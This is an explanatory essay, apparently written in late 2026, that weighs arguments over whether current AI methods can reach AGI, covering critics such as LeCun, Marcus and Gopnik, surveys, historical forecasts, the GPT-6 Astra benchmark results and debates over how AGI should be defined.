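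The importance of LeCun's objection depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI must be able to cook in a stranger's kitchen, the lack of capable robots is decisive for now. If it only has to do what people do at a computer, language models could still lead to AGI even if LeCun is entirely right about robots. His own alternative would also be a large neural network that learns from a lot of data, so its success would show that present methods were partly right.

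### Learning on the job

A language model normally does not get better at its work over several months, as a new employee usually does, because its developers fix the strengths of its connections before they release it. It can use whatever is in the current conversation, but nothing it works out there changes the network. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning without losing earlier knowledge, is difficult for neural networks because training on new material can overwrite what they learned before.

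The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists this lack of learning among the shortcomings that the AAAI panel identified in 2025, along with weak long-term planning and the absence of a humanlike memory for particular events. Developers have partly worked around the problem by letting agents keep notes. Astra's better result on ARC-AGI-3 came from a set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests, so some of the apparent inability to learn is due to missing storage.

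Notes help a lot in a game or a short project. They may help less with skills that are hard to put into words, such as driving, which Dreyfus argued experienced drivers do without following rules. A person who cannot form new memories could keep an excellent diary and still struggle to improve at the piano by reading it. But companies release new models every few months and could train each one on records of its predecessors' work. That would be a slow form of continual learning, but it might be enough for many jobs.

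### Reliability

LeCun has also argued that small errors accumulate when a model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each step has a probability p of being right, and one mistake ruins the job, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step job only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

That calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten, the rate of lasting errors drops from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of finishing rises to about 90%. Programmers often make mistakes but still deliver working software because they test it. The growth of METR's time horizons suggests that agents have also become better at correcting their mistakes, since they would almost never finish day-long tasks if their errors compounded without correction.

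Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, warned in 2018 that its answers often could not be fully trusted. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), posted on the day of the model's release, calls Astra impressive. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can reason with. He felt vindicated when ARC Prize found that Astra wrote compact descriptions of this kind as it played. For Marcus, the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects Astra to perform best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

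Marcus has a point about symbols, but the result does not clearly favour the systems he had in mind, because Astra developed its own shorthand for the rules of each game. If a neural network can learn to write and use symbols when they help, engineers may not need to build a separate symbolic component into it.

Reliability is difficult to judge from averages because AI ability is jagged, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that look no harder. ScienceBlog's *2026 Report* (2026) contrasts a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the same class of systems reading photographs of analogue clocks correctly only about half the time. Guessing would almost never succeed, since a clock face can show 720 different times to the minute, so ScienceBlog's comparison to flipping a coin is wrong, but the failure is still startling beside the medal. The result predates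 GPT-6, and newer models may have overcome this weakness, as they have many earlier ones. The more lasting problem for employers is that such failures are hard to predict from a model's successes.

On open-ended work, the evidence so far agrees with Marcus, since even Astra's successor fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's test.

### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

In the survey that sceptics cite most often, from the AAAI report, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

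Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% gave a university or similar institution as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and 53% came from North America. The respondents were therefore largely academics, who may know the weaknesses of current systems well but mostly do not build the largest ones.

Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on embodied AI. If the share for AGI was in this range, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people. In the chapter on embodied AI, AAAI warns of self-selection.

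Respondents may have interpreted "scaling up current AI approaches" differently. Some may have thought only of bigger networks and more text, while others may have included reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which were already producing better models but had not yet had their largest effects. The result is also compatible with the earlier survey by Grace and colleagues, whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, because a researcher can expect AGI within a few decades and still think it will take new ideas.

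Much of the relevant progress came later. METR's longest time horizons, for example, have grown more than twentyfold since AAAI published the report. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presented a video panel in December 2025 in which three contributors to the report discussed AGI again, but their discussion does not update the percentage. The 76% is good evidence that scepticism was mainstream among academic researchers in early 2025, but weak evidence of what they believe now.

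### Seventy years of forecasts

Predictions of AGI have a poor record. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, announced that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected them to handle the same range of problems as the human mind in the "visible future", and a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. By the mid-1980s machines still could not do most human work, and funding for the field was about to fall sharply.

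Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates clustered 15 to 25 years after the predictions were made, and experts gave much the same answers as everyone else. If people in 1960 and people in 2010 both expect AGI in about twenty years, their forecasts probably reflect something other than the state of the technology. Forecasters may choose twenty years because it is soon enough to interest an audience but too distant for anyone to hold them to it.

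The record of failed predictions gives good reason to distrust a forecaster's confidence, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI itself. Simon and Minsky were thinking of programs that followed explicit rules, on computers with a tiny fraction of today's power. Their failure shows that those methods did not produce AGI in the time they expected, but it does not test a different method with vastly more computing power. A long wait for any technology will also produce premature predictions, whether or not the technology eventually arrives.

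A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how little follows from the long wait alone. Suppose that AGI has some fixed but unknown chance of arriving each year, and that before the field began every value of that chance was equally likely. After n years without AGI, the probability that it will still not have arrived after another m years is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

The field is about 70 years old, so the formula gives a 71/91, or 78%, chance that AGI will not arrive in the next 20 years. The remaining 22% is neither negligible nor high. The formula also assumes that the chance is the same every year. This is unrealistic, because the computing power behind leading models has recently grown tenfold every year and a half, and it did not grow that fast in the 1970s. A serious forecast has to use evidence about current systems, which the formula ignores.

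Forecasters have also erred by expecting too little. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. Simon's chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late. But in a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. By the end of November 2026, AI had helped to settle two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. Recent errors about particular abilities have often been in this direction, though this does not show that forecasts of AGI as a whole are too cautious.

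### Which barriers have fallen

When critics name a specific barrier, later systems may get past it and prove them wrong. Dreyfus's general warning does not carry that risk. The examples below show how six such claims have held up.

| Barrier | Named by | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new tasks from little experience | Chollet | 2019 | Fell for unfamiliar abstract games; open for human skills in general |
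| Reasoning with a guarantee of correctness | AAAI | 2025 | Fell in mathematics, with the help of proof checkers; stands where no program can check the reasoning |
| Long-term planning | AAAI | 2025 | Falling in software, where models complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time |
| Continual learning | AAAI | 2025 | Stands, though notes and saved reasoning partly make up for it |
| A model of the physical world good enough for everyday action | LeCun | 2022 | Stands; no robot can do ordinary new tasks without training |
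| Reliability on open-ended work | Marcus | 2018 | Stands, though models are improving |

The second row is a mixed result for the sceptics. The AAAI report criticised language models for reasoning plausibly but without guarantees, and 61.8% of those who answered its questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is guaranteed by Lean, a symbolic system, while Claude's contribution came from a neural network. This partly supports the view that neural networks would need symbolic tools, but not the view that this need put such results decades away. Human mathematicians also rely on tools such as pen and paper, and nobody takes this to show that they lack general intelligence.

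Present methods have advanced furthest in games, mathematics and software, where a computer can score thousands of attempts quickly. In the areas where they still fall short, feedback is slow, expensive or disputed. A household robot, for instance, breaks real cups while it learns. Present methods may therefore need automatic feedback, in which case progress should slow sharply where that feedback runs out. METR's finding that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score counts against this, but the measurements are still too rough to show whether performance on those tasks is only a few years behind or will need a different method to catch up.

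## The claim that AGI already exists

People who argue about whether present methods will lead to AGI usually assume that it does not exist yet. Others think it already does. This claim predates GPT-6 Astra, and its earliest well-known version concerned models far weaker than today's.

### Language models as the first AGI

When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, they pointed out that language models could do things their developers had not directly trained them to do. As Musser explains, Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as independent. A pocket calculator beats any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. He considers language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it gives a machine a much broader range of abilities.

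Language does not have this role in people, who can lose the use of words through brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not separate language and reasoning so cleanly. That helps explain how training on text could produce a general system, but it doesn't establish how well the system must perform. On this view, AGI arrived with models that made elementary mistakes in many subjects, while most people would expect much more from a system announced as AGI.

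Two early AGI researchers told Musser that current systems fall short. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people do after reading far less than the whole internet. That standard is higher than human ability, so a machine could fail it and still match people. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. But a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be an AGI by most definitions, so his complaint counts against Astra only if he can do things it cannot, such as have original ideas.

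Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more casual version of the claim on the Big Technology podcast in December 2025. He said that AGI had gone "whooshing by" with less effect on the world than people had expected, and he proposed moving on to defining superintelligence. In the same conversation, he said that models still could not notice that they were unable to do something and then learn to do it.

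### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published a more careful case by four academics: Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher; Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist; Leon Bergen, a linguist; and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their argument, and Johnson summarises it for the University of California. In outline it goes like this:

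1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This takes breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real competence within them. There is no sharp boundary.
2. People have general intelligence, although nobody knows everything or can do every task. So general intelligence cannot require perfection or universal mastery.
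3. We credit other people with intelligence because of how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
4. The best language models hold adequate conversations, win gold medals at academic olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields.
5. They have not made revolutionary scientific discoveries, but neither have most people.
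6. So by reasonable standards, current language models have general intelligence.

For the conversational part of step 4, Johnson cites an experiment from March 2025 in which judges thought the model GPT-4.5 was human 73% of the time, more often than they thought the actual humans were.

Much of the remaining argument is an attempt to show that features people associate with intelligence are not necessary for it.

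| Supposed requirement | Why Chen and colleagues reject it |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | An oracle that answered accurately, but only when someone asked, would still be intelligent |
| A body | We would call an alien intelligent if it only talked to us by radio, and Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| Learning from few examples | A chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who needed one |
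| Freedom from invented facts | People have false memories and biases, and assert them confidently |
| A model of the physical world | This requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
| A humanlike design | The brain is only one way to build an intelligent system |

They accept that language models do not set their own goals, and that even agents typically act only after a user gives them a task, but they deny that this affects how intelligent the models are.

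### What philosophers objected

The comments at Daily Nous, many of them from philosophers, were mostly critical, though Martin Peterson found the article convincing. Several critics wrote quickly or said they were not experts on AI, but they found some real gaps.

Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues change their standard: they define AGI by the tasks that humans can do, then accuse anyone who insists on physical tasks of a bias towards humans. An alien that communicates by radio might be highly intelligent and still fail their definition if moving skilfully counts as a cognitive task. Chen and colleagues could limit the definition to non-physical tasks, as Google DeepMind does, but they would then have to defend that limit instead of treating the objection as prejudice.

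Will Conner raised the question of autonomy. Perhaps a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one area to another, form new goals in an unfamiliar situation and adapt as it pursues them. Someone who believes this will not accept that the oracle has general intelligence, so the example only restates the disagreement. Conner also thought Hawking was a poor comparison, since Hawking had a body and chose his own goals. Some definitions of AGI do require autonomy, including the one in OpenAI's charter. A system that only answers questions could be brilliant and still be unable to replace a manager, who has to decide what needs doing.

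Elisa Freschi replied to the chess example by arguing that a baby recognises a pattern in a little speech, while a language model relies on a huge quantity of text. Chen and colleagues are right that slow learners can end up as skilled as fast ones. But if both chess masters now had to learn the Japanese game shogi, the one who mastered chess in a year would probably learn it faster. A definition that includes learning new skills has to take that difference into account.

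Tim Maudlin objected to the third step. A table with a stored reply for every possible conversation would behave intelligently without being intelligent, as Block had argued in 1981. Maudlin concluded that behaviour is evidence of intelligence, but that the strength of that evidence depends on what else we know. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that factories make convincing imitations. We know that other people have brains like ours and that a language model came about very differently, so it is not mere bias to ask for more evidence from the model.

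That is a good reason for caution, though it does not show that the models fail. A language model cannot be Block's table, because no computer could store that table. Another reader asked Maudlin whether any performance could persuade him by itself. He said no, and added that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His objection also has little force against definitions of AGI that require only performance.

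Kenny Easwaran questioned the assumption that people have general intelligence at all. Turing had an exact idea of a universal computing machine, but it is not clear that he would have applied it to intelligence. Chen avoids this problem by concluding only that, insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too.

The argument also dismisses the supposed requirements for general intelligence one at a time, which does not show that a system could lack all of them and still be generally intelligent. David Duffy, who defended the article in the comments, compared language models to people with neurological deficits such as Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and said that such deficits do not deprive anyone of general intelligence. But Hawking, though paralysed, could remember what he had done the day before, and a person with amnesia can still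 decide to make lunch. A model without a body, lasting memory or goals of its own lacks all three at once.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. Someone could accept that a model has broad, humanlike competence and still deny that it is the autonomous worker described in OpenAI's charter.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

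The statements after Astra's release in September were much less exact. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

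Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes Brockman as saying "I think we're there" on AGI, while leaving readers to decide for themselves. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that he told reporters AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single big moment he once predicted. In an interview recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, according to 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*. AGI could arrive gradually, but nobody can test his claim because it leaves open both the standard for AGI and which model meets it.

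Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived in a reaction to Astra posted on 6 September (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such announcement of the year (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). In March he had cited the success of the AI agent OpenClaw and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in August he called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which would not yet make it general in the usual sense.

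Huang also wrote in his September post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would soon come online. He sells the chips, and Brockman helps run OpenAI, which sells Astra. Their commercial interest in the claim is a reason to give their word little weight. They could still be right, so the claim has to be judged on Astra's results.

### What Astra's results show

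The AGI Society, which supports research on AGI, compared those results with the tests that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026, finds that no test for AGI is generally accepted and that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a test or a definition.

There are many proposed tests for AGI. Turing's imitation game tests conversation. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. A chatbot could pass the imitation game without being able to attempt the coffee test, so a developer who chooses the test after seeing the results can make almost any system look good or bad.

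The AGI Society gives these scores for Astra, most of which OpenAI reported:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Difficult work by agents | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a text command line | 57.9% |
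| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating tasks | 41.4% |

To compare Astra with people, we need to know how people do on the same tasks. Astra's scores, from 41.4% at the bottom of the table to 99.9% at the top, don't show on their own where it is below or above human level. Few people could answer any of the FrontierMath questions, and a skilled worker might also fail many of the automation tasks.

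ARC-AGI-3 provides such a comparison, because people have also played its games and can solve all of them. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Earlier models did far worse. Forlini reports 7.8% for OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

Astra's lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to a task), which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from the provider adapter, which also preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The gap was wider when the model reasoned less. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter.

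*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the software's role. The adapter preserves reasoning that Astra has already done and supplies no solutions of its own. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher score may be the fairer comparison with them. The lower score is still a useful warning to anyone who plans to run Astra in a different set-up.

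*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter by December. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish better systems from worse ones. The AGI Society notes that ARC Prize warns against treating saturation of ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

ARC Prize designs its benchmarks to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, using tasks that people can do but machines cannot yet. A machine that fails is not an AGI by ARC Prize's definition, because there is something people can learn that it cannot. A machine that passes has closed that gap, but others may remain, just as someone who passes a driver's eye test may still be unable to drive. ARC-AGI-3, for example, does not include customers, deadlines or conflicting instructions. ARC Prize has replaced two earlier versions of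 the benchmark as models improved.

The AGI Society adds that abilities spread across several systems do not make any one of them general. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, but a stronger internal model had found the solution, and Astra formalised and checked the proof. The result is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but only weak evidence about Astra.

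### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on a more demanding test at the end of 2024. In Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. In shortened form, the tasks are:

1. Watch a new film and explain its plot, characters and motives without making anything up.
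2. Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert.
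7. Write books of Pulitzer Prize quality with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays of Oscar quality on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries of Nobel Prize quality on the same terms.
10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

If AI succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it fails, Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. In purely financial terms, Brundage breaks even if the probability of success is p, where

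2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), so p = 10/11, or about 91%.

On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That makes the count zero out of eight, though this is one bettor's count, not a ruling by the judges. The tenth task looks closest because AI has since helped put long proofs into Lean, but converting several famous proofs does not show that it can convert any proof. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the fourth task, but its small abstract games are a long way from "almost any" video game. Several of the other tasks are difficult because they require reliability. One good legal brief, for example, would not show that a system never invents a case.

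The AGI Society notes that Marcus and Brundage proposed treating success on eight of the tasks in their bet as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Failure would be much weaker evidence against it, because hardly any human could pass. Three of the tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, and a system that passes eight must do at least one of those three. The bet refers to AI "systems" in the plural, so three separate programs for film criticism, law and programming might win it for Brundage even if none of them were general.

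### Astra under three definitions

The three definitions from the start lead to different verdicts on Astra.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of paid work, so the obvious evidence would be a result on GDPval, the company's benchmark of professional tasks. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra. The available evidence suggests that Astra does not meet the definition. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of an employee's standard on Epoch AI's office tasks. If physical jobs count, Astra is even further from meeting the definition.

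On the DeepMind scale, Astra is at least an Emerging AGI, since Morris and colleagues gave that rating to much weaker models in 2023. It may also be a Competent AGI. It probably matches the median skilled adult on many non-physical tasks, and it has passed a hard test of learning unfamiliar games, but nobody has compared it with skilled adults across the full range of such tasks. Its outstanding mathematical ability is not enough to qualify it as Competent, because that level depends on performance across most tasks.

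Legg and Hutter's measure would give Astra a score, but it has no threshold for AGI. ARC-AGI-3 resembles a tiny sample of the tests they had in mind, because it puts an agent into unfamiliar environments and checks whether it can reach its goals. The results suggest that Astra would score well above earlier models on their measure. But they define an agent as whatever chooses the actions, so Astra with the adapter and Astra without it are different agents with separate scores.

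| Definition | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI on the evidence so far |
| DeepMind's levels | At least Emerging AGI; Competent AGI unproven |
| Legg and Hutter | A score, probably high, but no threshold |

Chen and colleagues would presumably call Astra an AGI, since they have already called weaker models AGIs. Someone who applies the charter could agree with them about all of Astra's results and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

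虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) takes the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived as proof that it has not, because a real arrival would end the argument. That would follow only if everyone meant the same thing by "AGI". Biologists have studied viruses for over a century and still disagree about whether viruses are alive, because they disagree about what counts as life.

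## The objection that "AGI" names nothing definite

Some critics doubt that anyone can say exactly what AGI is, in the way that biologists can say exactly what a virus is even while disagreeing about whether viruses are alive. If the term has no definite meaning, nobody can work out whether AGI is feasible.

Critics who say that "AGI" names nothing definite may mean that general intelligence does not exist, even in people. They may mean instead that every definition of AGI depends on somebody's values, or that AGI is a bad goal for research. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

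### Trade-offs between abilities

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a slide in her talks to AI researchers to deny that there is any general intelligence, "artificial or natural". In the Mindscape podcast episode *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, she rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that some people have more of than others. She says cognitive scientists find different abilities that trade off against one another.

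Gopnik's main example is the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A cook who wants to improve a soup can add a little salt, taste it and adjust again. This usually helps, but small changes will never turn the soup into a better dish of a different kind. To find that dish, the cook has to try strange combinations, most of which will be bad. Gopnik says nobody can explore and exploit at the same time.

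Computer scientists deal with the problem through simulated annealing, which takes its name from the heating and slow cooling of metal. The program makes random changes to a solution and keeps every improvement. In the standard version, it also keeps a change that makes the solution worse by an amount Δ with probability

e^(−Δ/T),

where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. If Δ is 1, the program keeps the worse solution about 90% of the time when T is 10, but less than 1% of the time when T is 0.2. It therefore wanders widely at first and later settles on a good solution close by.

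Gopnik thinks childhood is evolution's way of doing this. In her group's experiments, adults did better than four-year-olds when a problem had an obvious solution, but four-year-olds did better than university students when the solution was unlikely. Young brains form many new connections, then strengthen some and lose the rest, which makes them more effective but less flexible. She told Scientific American that the same flexibility makes young children poor long-term planners. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* reports a similar pattern in other animals.

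This is good evidence against a single scale of intelligence, but weaker evidence against AGI. One annealing program can both explore and exploit by changing its temperature, T, and a company could run some copies of a model as explorers and others as planners. Gopnik notes that some ants and bees scout while others work. Under the usual definition, an AGI also only has to match people, who face the same trade-offs, so a machine that planned as well as an adult would not need to explore better than one.

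Gopnik also said that even young children explored the computer game Minecraft far better than AI agents did. That was before Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3. In any case, the limited ability of those agents does not make the idea of AGI incoherent.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Yann LeCun reaches Gopnik's conclusion with a different argument. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued on a podcast that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. One of his examples is chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as calling "AGI" a misnomer for this reason and preferring "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

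A simple count supports him. There are 2^400, or about 10^120, possible black-and-white pictures of 20 by 20 pixels. If someone sorted all of them into two groups at random, storing the result would require a table with an entry for every picture, far more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Brains and computers can therefore learn only rules with some structure, which are a tiny fraction of all possible rules.

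Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. But he called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he considers brains and today's large AI models approximations of such a system. On the chess example, he granted that the world's best player may not play perfectly, but replied that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

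The theoretical part of this reply does not establish general intelligence. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, given enough time and memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. A system that can run a program may also be unable to find it. The examples of chess and the 747 are more persuasive, because they show how far human abilities extend beyond anything evolution prepared us for. But no single person could build a 747, so that example may show the generality of a large, organised society better than that of one brain.

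LeCun and Hassabis disagree more about terminology than about feasibility. A forum post, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes LeCun as accepting that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". Most people would call such a machine an AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that LeCun also said in 2026 that real intelligence shows when someone solves new problems without prior training. That ability is close to what others mean by "general".

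### Whose abilities and which work count

People who agree that AGI could exist still have to decide what would count as AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that this is never a purely technical decision. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Calling a patient "healthy", for example, describes the patient's body and also implies that it is in a good state. Anyone who defines AGI likewise has to decide which abilities are worth having and which machines are worth building.

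Blili-Hamelin and colleagues identify nine choices that definitions of AGI make, often without saying so:

| Choice | One answer | A different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does only paid work count? | Yes, in OpenAI's charter | No; Morris and colleagues include tasks that people value for other reasons |
| Must the machine act in the physical world? | No, in the DeepMind levels | Yes, in Wozniak's coffee test |
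| Must it work as a human mind does? | No; Morris and colleagues consider only results | Yes, if AGI requires consciousness, for example |
| Must it be general? | Yes, for most people who use the term "AGI" | No; Bostrom asks only that it achieve what human intelligence can |
| What is it compared with? | One person, in most tests | A company or all of humanity, which Bostrom also considers |
| Does intelligence include choosing good goals? | No; for Legg and Hutter it is the ability to achieve goals | Yes, if an intelligent agent should be able to question its goals |
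| Must the definition be measurable? | Yes, for Morris and colleagues | No; nobody knows how to measure the intelligence of all humanity |
| Which tasks matter most? | The ones language models do well, for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Arithmetic and logic as well, for Marcus |
| Does one factor explain scores on different tests? | Yes, for researchers who look for such a factor in AI | No, for critics of the idea in psychology |

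Definitions of intelligence differ on whether it includes judging which goals are worth pursuing, and this difference is easy to overlook. Bostrom imagined a machine whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could be extremely intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition, but someone who thinks intelligence includes judgment about goals would say the machine lacks an important part of it.

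Psychologists call the single factor in the last row *g*. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and some psychologists explain this by a general ability that affects all the scores. But the correlations could instead have several separate causes, such as good schooling, good health and familiarity with tests. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, told *Scientific American* that intelligence tests capture a culture's current values and conditions. Schoolchildren now learn calculus, which was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but this does not make them more intelligent.

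Two of the definitions that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss show how much these choices can make definitions differ. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a "Modern Turing Test" for what they call artificial capable intelligence, which measures success by whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Wozniak's coffee test measures success by practical help in the home. A trading program might pass only the first test, and a good household robot only the second.

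Morris and colleagues seem to avoid such judgements, because they present their levels as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that one scale can serve all these purposes equally well. For example, a model that was mediocre at most tasks but excellent at designing viruses would rate low as a general system, yet might be more dangerous than a higher-rated one.

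AGI can still be defined. A poverty line also depends on a judgement about what people need, but once a government has set the line, statisticians can count the people below it. The question of whether AGI is feasible is unclear until the person asking it defines the term. It may then have a definite answer, though the choice of definition still needs defending. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not deny this. They want people to state their values openly and to give a say to those whom the technology will affect.

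### AGI as a research goal

A year later, the same three researchers and thirteen others urged their field to stop treating AGI as its "north star", the one goal that guides everything else. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that make it hard to choose good goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes all six worse:

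1. Illusion of consensus: a shared word hides disagreement about the goal. Two laboratories may both say they are working on AGI and be trying to build quite different things.
2. Supercharging bad science: vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can test. In one case, researchers described a model's ability to link objects to their visual context as evidence of "imagination".
3. Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one. The paper gives universal intelligence, the measure proposed by Legg and Hutter, as an example.
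4. Goal lottery: a goal wins through luck or incentives instead of merit. Researchers chase the top score on a popular benchmark because it brings money and prestige, even if the score predicts little about real use.
5. Generality debt: developers call a system "general" and put off deciding what it is for. The name comes from technical debt, the shortcuts in a program that cost more to fix later. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a system meant for every environment has none.
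6. Normalised exclusion: a small group sets goals that affect everyone. Few universities can afford the computing power that large companies use, and people who claim that AI will replace experts often do not consult those experts.

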